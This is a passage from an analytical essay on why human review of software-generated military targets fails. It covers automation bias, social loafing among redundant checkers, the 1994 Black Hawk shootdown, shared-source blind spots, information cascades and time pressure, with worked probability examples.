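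Participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after the robot gave unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about half the time. Medindia, a health news site, reports that the advice was random and that about 67 per cent of participants changed their minds, although they knew the machine had limited ability and could be wrong. The site does not make clear whether the 67 per cent refers to people or to individual decisions. Anyone who follows random advice on yes-or-no questions will drift towards 50 per cent accuracy, however good their own judgment.

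Participants trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and varying how human a virtual robot looked had only a modest effect. Interviews and questionnaires indicated that participants had taken the decisions seriously, so Holbrook inferred that they over-trusted the machine even though they wanted to be right.

That makes indifference an unlikely explanation, but uncertainty is still a possible one. According to UC Merced, participants never learned whether their final choices were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. A person who is warned that a machine may be wrong still does not know how often it is wrong, and if she doubts what she has seen, she may take its second opinion because she has nothing better. A commander who receives a damage report after each strike could in principle learn more, but a report on whether a building was destroyed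 does not necessarily establish what was in it.

### Algorithm aversion

The analyst can also rely on the machine too little. In the first arithmetical example, if she overrules the machine whenever they disagree, her accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent and she rejects 1,425 genuine rocket stores. Overruling it may still be right if wrongful strikes do enough harm. If she does it because she dislikes taking instructions from software, or because she once saw the machine make a foolish mistake, it is algorithm aversion. According to research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable.

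Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of aversion in combat. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A later section examines the incident.

Aversion may still get less attention than it deserves. Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act, even when the outcomes are the same. A targeting officer who wrongly approves a clinic as a target may face an inquiry, but if she wrongly rejects a real rocket store and its rockets kill people a week later, few will trace those deaths to her decision.

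The same analyst can follow the machine when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, so the two failures are not simply opposite ends of one scale. Being more suspicious of the machine in general would make her less likely to accept false flags but also more likely to reject true ones. To reduce both errors, she has to tell the machine's good outputs from its bad ones, which requires evidence from outside the machine and time to look at it.

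## Why people check less when others are checking too

One remedy for an analyst who relies too heavily on software is to have someone else look at the same folder. Two people should catch more mistakes than one, and the planned strike on the warehouse goes through at least five people. But they all know that others are involved, which can affect how closely they look and whether they speak up about what they find.

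### Duty, effort and assumption

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of the students who thought they alone were listening went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening too. Darley and Latané concluded that each student felt less obliged to act when others shared the duty to help and the blame for doing nothing.

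These students knew that something was wrong. The equivalent on a targeting staff is an analyst who has seen the delivery vans in last week's photograph, feels uneasy about them, and keeps quiet because the lawyer and the commander have the same folder.

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Cymek (2024) reviews the research in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* and reports that people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate what each person contributed, when a co-worker performs well, and when one person's work merely duplicates another's. An analyst who loafs skims the folder and never takes in the vans, so she has no doubts to keep quiet about.

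A conscientious analyst can also miss the vans because she assumes that the imagery specialist has already confirmed what the building is for. That assumption is often correct, and a staff could not function if everyone repeated everyone else's work. It causes trouble when the specialist thought his job was to describe the vehicles and assumed that the building's function was already established in the database.

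How to restore the check depends on why it lapsed. An analyst who merely assumed that the specialist had considered the building's function will probably look into it herself once someone tells her he had not. One who is loafing may go on skimming as long as nobody can trace a miss to her. One who already has a doubt can raise it without more information, but she needs to know that doing so is her job.

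### Rank, orders and specialisation

Military organisation can strengthen all of these tendencies. The commander formally answers for the strike, so a junior analyst may feel that objecting is the commander's job. Her work also becomes part of a product that a senior officer signs, which makes her effort hard to see. The next reader can take that officer's signature as a sign that somebody on the staff has tested the facts. Hospitals have similar problems with double-checking drug doses. According to interview studies that Cymek reviews, staff may feel less responsible, defer to authority, or neglect the second check when time is short.

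Orders narrow what people check. A missile crew ordered to verify coordinates will verify them, and can infer from the order that people with more information have already decided the rest. A crew member who wonders about the building at those coordinates has to reopen a question that seems settled.

Specialisation has a more mixed effect. The lawyer and the imagery specialist do not duplicate each other's work, so the research on loafing suggests that each would make more effort. But specialisation also makes it easier for each to assume that the other has done a check, and harder to find out if he has not. The lawyer may be unable to judge a satellite image, and the imagery specialist may not know which facts the legal advice depends on.

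An approval log helps to identify individual effort only if it also records what each person opened.

### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka and colleagues, who ran the flight-simulator experiment, also tested whether a second person would protect against automation bias. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as prone to omission and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced only the commission errors. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that the bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

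The crews made errors at the same rate as people working alone. A second person who watched the instruments as carefully as a solo operator should have caught some of the first person's misses. The experiment could not show why the second person did not reduce errors. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that Skitka's team did not directly measure how much each crew member monitored. Both members may have checked the instruments less often, or both may have checked them and still followed the aid.

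Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted how often people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, spent about 48 minutes in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Everyone did two tasks alone, one involving mental arithmetic and the other a coolant exchange. In a third task, the automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, and participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking on two raw readings. Some believed that they alone were responsible for checking, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

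Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85 each. The gap grew during the session, as people with a partner checked slightly less over time and people working alone checked slightly more. Between them, the two partners in a pair checked an average of 125 diagnoses. That was not significantly more than one person checked alone, although with so few participants the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. If both partners had checked as many diagnoses as people working alone, and their choices of what to check had been unrelated, they would have covered about 137.

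This drop in effort barely showed in the questionnaires. People with a partner agreed less that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation and felt about as liable as people who worked alone. A supervisor would have learned very little about how often these participants checked by asking whether they still took the task seriously.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the missing checks did no harm. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25 per cent fewer failures than those who worked alone. Even with both partners' detections combined, pairs did no better than one person. When participants who shared the monitoring expected feedback on their individual performance,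 they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This is good evidence of loafing, because only the expected evaluation differed between the two conditions.

### Inspecting after someone else

Most people in a targeting chain work one after another, and each sees what the previous person concluded. Experiments suggest that seeing this conclusion has more effect on checking than knowing that another person is involved.

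Cymek summarises a 2022 study of simulated quality control in chemical production, in which she and Manzey varied whether the second inspector saw the first inspector's ratings. When the ratings were hidden, neither inspector reduced their effort. Second inspectors checked substantially less when they saw ratings from a highly reliable partner. First inspectors did not, possibly because someone else would see their ratings. Despite the reduced effort, pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals did.

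In her 2024 experiments, Cymek tested whether the same thing happened when people had only one task. Participants searched images for rare targets, as a radiologist reading mammograms would. Each of the two experiments had about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, there was again no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they found a similar number of targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

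An inspector can search for less time without being careless, because they can deal quickly with places that somebody has already marked. The danger is in the unmarked areas, such as the shop sign in the warehouse photograph.

Other results that Cymek reviews show how much a partner's record matters. In a study of document checking, second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In a study of ultrasound images, telling second inspectors that their partner was very experienced did not reduce the number of faults they found. The supposed expert had caught only 66 per cent of the faults, so participants could see that their own work was needed. A reputation for reliability therefore seems to matter less than a run of work in which the second person finds nothing to correct, which good software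 often produces.

### A machine as the first inspector

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) examined what happens when the partner is a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

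Students in the team condition watched an industrial robot arm that appeared to photograph circuit boards, then received images with red marks around the defects. The robot did not actually inspect anything. The marks were correct throughout the first three blocks of 80 images, but in the fourth block five defects had no mark. Students who worked alone saw the same boards without any marks.

The students in the team condition found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups uncovered similar areas, usually around nine-tenths of each image, spent similar amounts of time searching, and gave similar ratings of their effort and responsibility for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the team condition kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Parasuraman and Manzey described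 the same kind of inattentive looking in their review of automation bias.

The reported p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same statistic would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The prediction was made in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the evidence is weaker than 0.029 suggests. The result may also reflect practice, because students who worked alone had spent three blocks finding defects without help.

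Even if the difference is real, it may not be social loafing. The robot had been right for three-quarters of the session, and people become complacent about reliable tools even when they don't see them as teammates. To distinguish social loafing from this complacency, the experiment would have needed another group that received the same marks from a human partner or from something described as an inspection program. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), participants filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. Cymek and colleagues report that participants performed no differently in a team than alone.

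There is better evidence that people can give a machine's advice the same weight as a colleague's. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues assigned 62 American military cadets to work with either a human or a robot assistant for three months. The assistant helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in a command simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then advised minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

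The nearly identical rates suggest that a familiar robot can influence people about as much as a familiar person can, at least in a group this small. But the cadets were weighing values, and the dilemma had no factual error for them to catch. Tossell and colleagues therefore show that a machine can take a colleague's place as an adviser, but not that people check its work less.

### Giving, relaying and obeying orders

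Loafing experiments measure effort. Other studies measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) asked in *Only giving orders?* whether this feeling passes from the person who obeys an order to the person who gives it.

In the first experiment, groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05, and the other did neither. In the free condition, the agent chose the key while the commander watched. In the other condition, the commander chose the key, ordered the agent to press it, and was also paid for each shock.

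Every key press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and both women estimated the delay. People usually judge the interval between an action and its result to be shorter when the action is voluntary. The researchers therefore took shorter estimates as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency. Afterwards, they asked participants how responsible they had felt in each role.

| Role | Felt responsibility | Average estimate of the delay |
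|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 89% | 437 milliseconds |
| Agent, obeying an order | 41% | 487 milliseconds |
| Commander, giving the order | 81.5% | 477 milliseconds |
| Commander, only watching | Not reported | 475 milliseconds |

Agents who obeyed orders felt less than half as responsible as those who chose freely, and their estimates of the delay were longer. Commanders accepted most of the responsibility when asked, but their estimates were almost the same whether they had ordered the action or merely watched it. Caspar and colleagues took these estimates as an indirect measure of agency and concluded that neither person felt much of it when one ordered the other to act. But the measure was developed for people's own movements, so the commanders' estimates may reflect only the fact that someone else pressed the key.

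Many officers pass on orders that they neither originate nor carry out. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) compared participants who decided whether to order a shock with participants who passed on the experimenter's order. Sense of agency did not differ between the two roles, whether a human or a robot delivered the shock. In a separate brain-scanning study, regions associated with empathy responded equally to the victim's pain in both roles, but more weakly than in participants from an earlier experiment who had delivered the shocks themselves. If these results apply to a headquarters, deciding on a strike may feel more like passing on an order for one than the difference in formal authority suggests.

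*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), by Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, compared civilian students, junior officer cadets, senior cadets and privates. The civilians and senior cadets judged the delay to be shorter when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders. Junior cadets and privates showed no such difference. Even when free to choose, the junior cadets gave longer estimates than the civilians, which suggests a weaker sense of agency in general. Whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders made no difference to the results.

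Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training might strengthen the sense of agency, but their evidence is limited because they compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people through training. When choosing freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the junior cadets. It seems less likely that the army had simply kept those who had the strongest sense of agency, since junior cadets who stayed showed a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

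Raising an objection may not restore the sense of agency either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-scanning study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when disobeying orders, even when disobeying spared someone harm.

Salatino and colleagues extended this research to AI in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025). According to the preprint, cadets acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, was stronger in morally difficult situations, but they reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of the two AI systems. These findings need not conflict, since the first concerns the type of situation and the second concerns the presence of AI, but they show why a single score for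 "responsibility" would be misleading.

None of these measures shows whether a person would notice a wrong target. Participants in the shock experiments knew what each key did and had no faulty record to find. An analyst could feel little authorship of a strike and still examine every photograph out of habit or fear of making a mistake. The students who inspected circuit boards with the robot felt as responsible as those working alone but found fewer defects. Counting the errors people find is a better way to judge whether a staff checks its targets than asking how responsible they feel.

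### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The Air Force's accident board blamed a chain of failures. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reviewed those failures and drew on interviews with more than 160 people.

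The fighters' job was to search the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered it. Nobody had told the pilots that the Black Hawks were already there. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters' flying times only "as required", because their plans changed often. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft over Turkey, was supposed to track and control aircraft in the zone and identify unknown ones. The crew knew the helicopters had left the town of Zakhu and were heading east.

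When the F-15 pilots picked up two unknown contacts on radar, they tried to identify them with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. IFF sends a radio signal to another aircraft, whose transponder should return a coded reply. The pilots got no reliable reply. They twice reported the contacts to the AWACS, whose crew had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft nearby, but nobody warned them about the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews could not hear the exchange because they were on a different radio frequency.

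The pilots then went to look, as the rules required. Each made one pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed attack helicopters. The wingman had been unable to identify them but did not say so when the lead pilot asked him to confirm. The lead pilot fired at one helicopter and directed the wingman to fire at the other. The wingman was also the squadron commander, so his seniority was not enough to make him voice his uncertainty.

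An officer aboard the AWACS could also have intervened. He represented the commanders on the ground and had authority to stop an engagement. Standing orders required pilots to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but these pilots did not. According to the board's senior legal adviser, the board thought the pilots had reason to believe the officer was listening. He was, but he testified that he did not expect them to act so quickly and did not think they had committed to an attack yet. He was also considering whether the helicopters might be bait in an Iraqi trap. Each side could therefore find the other's silence reassuring, since the pilots heard no objection and the officer heard no request for permission to fire.

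The assumption that someone else has checked explains much of this, but not all of it. A pilot who reports an unknown aircraft twice and hears nothing about friendly helicopters can reasonably conclude that the controllers have looked and found none. The division of work aboard the AWACS may have encouraged the controllers to make a similar assumption. One controller handled the operation's aircraft travelling to and from the zone, another handled those inside it, and a surveillance team identified aircraft that did not belong to the operation. A friendly helicopter that appeared as an unknown contact could therefore be no one's clear responsibility.

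The organisational scholar Scott Snook argued in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that responsibility had become diffuse within the AWACS crew. He also described a "practical drift", in which each unit's habits had gradually moved away from the written rules meant to coordinate the units. His account fits the schedule without helicopter times and the missing report to the command officer. Social loafing is harder to establish because nobody can compare the controllers' effort that morning with what each would have done alone.

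There are other possible explanations, especially for the pilots' behaviour. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation had discipline problems and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots. One official thought the rivalry might have led the two pilots on 14 April to rush. About a week before that date, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the command officer's instruction to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had then told the fighters' representative that the command officer's word was final. The two pilots may have failed to contact the command officer because they saw little need for his approval, not because they trusted him to be checking. Officials also said that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no reason to hurry.

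The identification equipment mattered mainly because it failed to warn the pilots. A clear friendly reply would probably have prevented the shootdown. The president of the accident board thought the pilots had received no reply because the Black Hawks were using the wrong code. GAO found that he was mistaken, because at some of the settings the pilots described, their equipment should have received a reply regardless of the code. The Air Force could not establish the cause in a later analysis.

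Even so, the case is not a strong example of automation bias. The pilots asked the AWACS and then went to look for themselves, rather than treating the missing reply as proof that the helicopters were hostile. The missing reply may have made them readier to see an enemy, but the available evidence is not enough to separate its effect from that of expecting no friendly aircraft in the zone. The AWACS crew also had correct electronic information and did not pass it on, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

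Within 24 hours, commanders had changed the rules of engagement, defined the AWACS crew's duties more precisely and added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule. Fighter pilots could then know before take-off when to expect Black Hawks in the zone, even if nobody on the AWACS told them.

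## Why checks that share a source miss the same errors

If four people checking a target tend to miss the same errors, together they will catch few more than one of them would alone, even if each checks as carefully as they would without the others. Extra people help more when they tend to miss different errors.

The usual case for layered review rests on multiplication. Suppose *k* people check target folders independently and each misses a share *m* of the errors. The probability that all of them miss a given error is then *m*^*k*. If each misses 30 per cent and there are four of them, that is 0.3^4, or 0.0081, so about 8 wrong targets in 1,000 would get past everyone. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative and do not describe any real staff.)

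Engineers apply the same rule to machines. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of two parts that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001, which is far too small to confirm in a laboratory. But failures are often linked. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical, so it failed in the same way within milliseconds. Two officers who read the same wrong database entry can likewise make the same error.

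### Adding a blind spot to the formula

Let *c* be the share of errors that nobody can see because everyone uses the same record or output (shared-source misses). Each person misses each remaining error with probability *q*, independently of the others. One person then misses *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* of all errors, and *k* people jointly miss *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*.

Suppose *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.125. Each person still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30 per cent, of errors, so a supervisor who measured them one at a time could not tell this staff from the first. But all four together now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^4, or about 20 per cent, roughly 25 times the independent figure.

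| People checking | Wrong targets that pass, per 1,000: independent checks | Wrong targets that pass, per 1,000: shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 212.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 201.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 200.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 200.0 |

When everyone shares a blind spot, a second person helps but a fourth and fifth add almost nothing, because the joint miss rate can never fall below *c*, the share of errors that none of them can see. Studying the same record harder does not help either. Halving *q*, each person's chance of missing a visible error, leaves the joint miss rate of four people at 20 per cent, whereas halving *c* cuts it to 10. Even a small blind spot matters. If one error in a hundred is invisible to everyone and each person still misses 30 per cent overall, four people jointly miss about 1.7 per cent, about twice the rate expected if their misses were independent.

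Some real errors are hard for every checker to catch, which puts them somewhere between visible and invisible. Downer points out that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to ingest birds of up to four pounds, however much the engines' designs differ. Similarly, analysts who learned to recognise rocket launchers from the same training pictures may all mistake a good decoy for a real one, even if each looks at a different photograph.

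Software can create a blind spot by leaving things out, even when every entry in the record is correct. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen that shows one highlighted building after the software has dropped the alternatives. Talbert, an American reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight. Everyone downstream works from the same shortlist, so none of them can object that something is missing from it. Talbert recounts a training exercise in which software monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered, and moved that camera's pictures down the list. An analyst found the man by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor had suggested that he was gone. This is one participant's anecdote, but the second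 sensor mattered because anyone looking only at the pictures the software ranked highly had no reason to search the others.

### Two people who each try less

In these examples, each person works just as hard whatever the others do. If people make less effort because a colleague is also checking, adding a second checker may not make up for the lost effort. Two independent checkers who each miss a share *s* of errors jointly miss *s*². If one person working alone misses 30 per cent, the two do better only if *s*² is below 0.3, which means each must miss less than about 55 per cent.

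Each member of a pair could miss almost twice as many errors as a person working alone before the pair missed more than that person. A shared blind spot lowers that limit somewhat. If a fifth of all errors are invisible to both people, each must miss less than about 48 per cent of all errors for the pair to do better.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan replied that more guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons. One event can defeat several supposedly separate safeguards, which engineers call a common-mode failure. People check less thoroughly when others are checking too. People who feel better protected also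 take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

The first two reasons, the shared record and loafing, are sometimes hard to tell apart. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that the fault escaped partly because there were so many reviewers. That is possible, but a hundred diligent people would also have missed it if they had all compared the switches with the same wrong drawing. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses a clearer example, the Black Hawk shootdown, in which two pilots provided no effective check because each assumed that the other had identified the helicopters.

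Overcompensation differs because it changes how many errors enter the chain. A commander who knows that five people review every nomination may accept weaker evidence or ask for a longer list. If the reviewers pass a fifth of wrong nominations and the number of wrong nominations doubles, the number of wrong strikes also doubles.

How much any of this matters depends on numbers that nobody has published. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how strongly Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's model a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn replaced this with a proportional loss, first of 15 per cent and then of 5. If effectiveness means an independent chance of stopping the attack, the whole force has these chances of success:

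| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15 per cent of effectiveness per added guard | Each loses 5 per cent of effectiveness per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered a proportional loss more plausible, because people experienced in guarding such sites use large forces, which they would be unlikely to do if effectiveness collapsed at six guards. He also gave reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and only a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. A targeting staff could benefit similarly, since an analyst with half as many folders has more time to open the photographs.

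Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise objected that the pitfalls of redundancy had received too much emphasis. He divided linked failures into those with a common external cause and those in which one failure causes another. A wrong database entry is an example of the first kind. The second kind includes a mistaken approval that leads to another, which can happen even when the second person has examined separate evidence.

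### When approvals outweigh a doubt

The extreme case is an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use the term for cases where a person who has seen what others decided does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. She is drawing a sensible conclusion from what other competent people did, and need not be lazy or afraid of her superiors to do so.

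Suppose that half of all nominated buildings are rocket stores and that the software labels 70 per cent of buildings correctly. An analyst, an imagery specialist and a targeting officer can each judge a building from their own evidence, also with 70 per cent accuracy. For the warehouse, the officer's evidence is the photograph with the shop sign, which suggests it holds no rockets. But the folder already contains the software's label and approvals from the analyst and the specialist, and she believes that each of them formed an independent view.

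A finding that is right 70 per cent of the time changes the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The officer counts three findings that favour a rocket store and one, her own, that opposes it. Hers cancels one of the three, which leaves odds of 2.33², or about 5.4 to 1. That is a probability of 84 per cent, and she approves.

The analyst and the specialist had merely accepted the label. The staff therefore has one piece of evidence for a rocket store, the label, and one against, the officer's doubt, so the probability is 50 per cent. But the commander sees a label and three approvals. If he counts them as four separate findings, he puts the probability at 97 per cent. If he realises that the officer would have approved whatever her photograph showed, he leaves out her approval and still gets 93 per cent. He doesn't learn of her doubt, the only independent evidence anyone had added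 to the label, because she passed on only her decision.

A stricter standard of proof offers limited protection. If the staff had required 90 per cent certainty, the officer would have stopped this nomination, but with two more empty approvals in the folder it would still have passed.

Cascades can go wrong even if nobody simply copies the machine. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another, and each has private evidence of equal accuracy but sees only the decisions, not the evidence, of those before them. Once approvals outnumber refusals by two, everyone after that approves too. If each person's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the model gives a long line of people about a 75 per cent chance of settling on the right answer, so a hundred people in sequence would do little better than one. If nine people instead wrote down their views separately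 and then took a majority vote, they would be right 90 per cent of the time.

The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else does best to follow immediately, so their decisions reveal nothing about their own evidence. Decision-support software usually gives its answer first, and staff who think it is more accurate than themselves have the same reason to follow it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that those who decide later are better off if the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, rather than slightly more, because the second person then uses her own judgment and the rest can learn from her decision. They suggest that it may be wise not to tell a doctor giving a second opinion what the first doctor concluded.

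A long row of approvals may reflect the evidence of only one or two people, so a modest amount of new public evidence can end a cascade. In the warehouse example, however, hearing about the photograph alone would lower the commander's estimate from 93 to 84 per cent. The estimate would fall to 50 per cent only if he also learned that the first two approvals had repeated the label.

The model fits a target folder imperfectly because the folder contains evidence that a reader can examine, as well as signatures. It fits the commander's position better because he may see only a slide.

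### Doubts that disappear in the summary

The slide is short because of uncertainty absorption, which March and Simon discuss in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). A commander who receives only the conclusion can still reject it, but he usually has no grounds to do so.

Small doubts also compound. Suppose an analyst thinks it 90 per cent likely that an old report refers to this particular warehouse. If it does, she thinks it 80 per cent likely that the report was right about the rockets, and if it was, 70 per cent likely that they are still there. Each step is only probable, and a colleague who omits "probably" from one sentence seems to change very little. But the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, while the slide shows a rocket store. A commander who felt uneasy about it would not know to ask about the age of the report, which was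 the weakest point.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies relied on one unreliable defector for much of their information about Iraq's biological weapons. The commission that later investigated the intelligence failure discussed this reliance at length, according to the Arms Control Association. The intelligence estimate contained numerous qualifications, but officials, including the president, made definitive public statements.

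Summarising was only one cause. Officials who wanted support for a war had reasons to leave out doubts, and the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. Iraq had previously hidden weapons programmes, which led analysts to dismiss evidence that it no longer had any. Even if staff had kept every caveat, they might still have reached the wrong conclusion.

Professional habits can also encourage analysts to leave out uncertainty. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) drew on nearly 400 declassified American estimates and argued that much of the theory and practice of intelligence analysis aims to reduce or eliminate uncertainty, even where that is impossible. They recommended assessing it instead. An analyst who sees remaining doubt as a sign of unfinished work has a reason to remove it before her superior reads the report.

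An extra layer of review can therefore do harm if the reviewer also shortens the folder. He may catch one error and delete the caveat that would have let the next person catch another. Downer describes a comparable trade-off in aircraft, where adding engines makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that one explodes.

### What a separate source adds

Extra checks can still help, but their source can matter more than their accuracy. Suppose the staff of four with the shared blind spot adds a fifth person. If she works from the same record and catches every error visible in it, about 200 of every 1,000 wrong targets still pass. If she uses unrelated evidence and misses half of all errors, only 100 pass.

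Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by designing them differently or having them measure different things. Downer cites aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and US Navy navigators who compare a satellite position with bearings taken on landmarks. He reports that in experiments, varied designs were safer than identical duplicates, but less safe than they would have been if fully independent.

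For the warehouse, the separate source might be a recent photograph from the street or a person who knows the town. Talbert recommends that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike. A second person can then judge the evidence afresh, but if both look at the same shortlist, neither will see what the software left out. In the 2026 Iran war, a chain missed an error in the Minab record but caught one in a report about a Chinese ship. A later section compares the two.

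It can be hard to tell whether two sources are separate. Downer mentions a Lockheed airliner whose engines failed together because the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and left the same seals out of each. Two intelligence reports may likewise come from different agencies but repeat one informant, or new satellite images may carry labels that software copied from the old database. To rule this out, somebody has to trace each report to its origin, and a staff with a long list of targets may not have time.

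## What happens to checking when recommendations arrive quickly

Software can produce recommendations much faster than people can review them. The faster recommendations arrive, the less time a staff has to trace reports and find separate sources.

### What a review staff can handle

Suppose a targeting cell receives 40 recommendations an hour, and each takes one person six minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take four reviewers working full time. The cell has three, who can properly review only 30 an hour.

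If the three reviewers spend six minutes on each recommendation, ten go unreviewed every hour. After an eight-hour shift the backlog is 80, and clearing it would take all three another two hours and 40 minutes, even if nothing new arrived. The cell could instead refuse ten recommendations an hour or add a fourth reviewer, but four reviewers could only just keep up and would have no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell. The remaining option is to cut each review to four and a half minutes.

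Shorter reviews are the easiest choice because hardly anyone will notice them. A commander can see a backlog and will probably object to refusals, and an extra reviewer has to come from another job. If the reviewers just work faster, everything looks fine because the log lists 40 completed reviews an hour.

When recommendations arrive quickly, the effect on errors depends on which checks reviewers skip. Suppose a reviewer normally spends four and a half minutes reading the folder and 90 seconds comparing it with evidence from elsewhere. Skipping the comparison shortens her review by only a quarter, but she can no longer catch a miss that arises because the folder and the recommendation rely on the same source. She may well drop that step first, because its absence would be less visible than an empty box on the form.

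"Speed" can refer to the time available for each item, the total number of items or the deadline for acting. With less time per item, a reviewer takes in less of the folder. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, summarise earlier research showing that people under time pressure work faster, concentrate on what seems most important and ignore the rest. A hurried reviewer would ignore details like the delivery vans in the warehouse photograph. People under time pressure also tend to stick to one familiar method, even a poor one.

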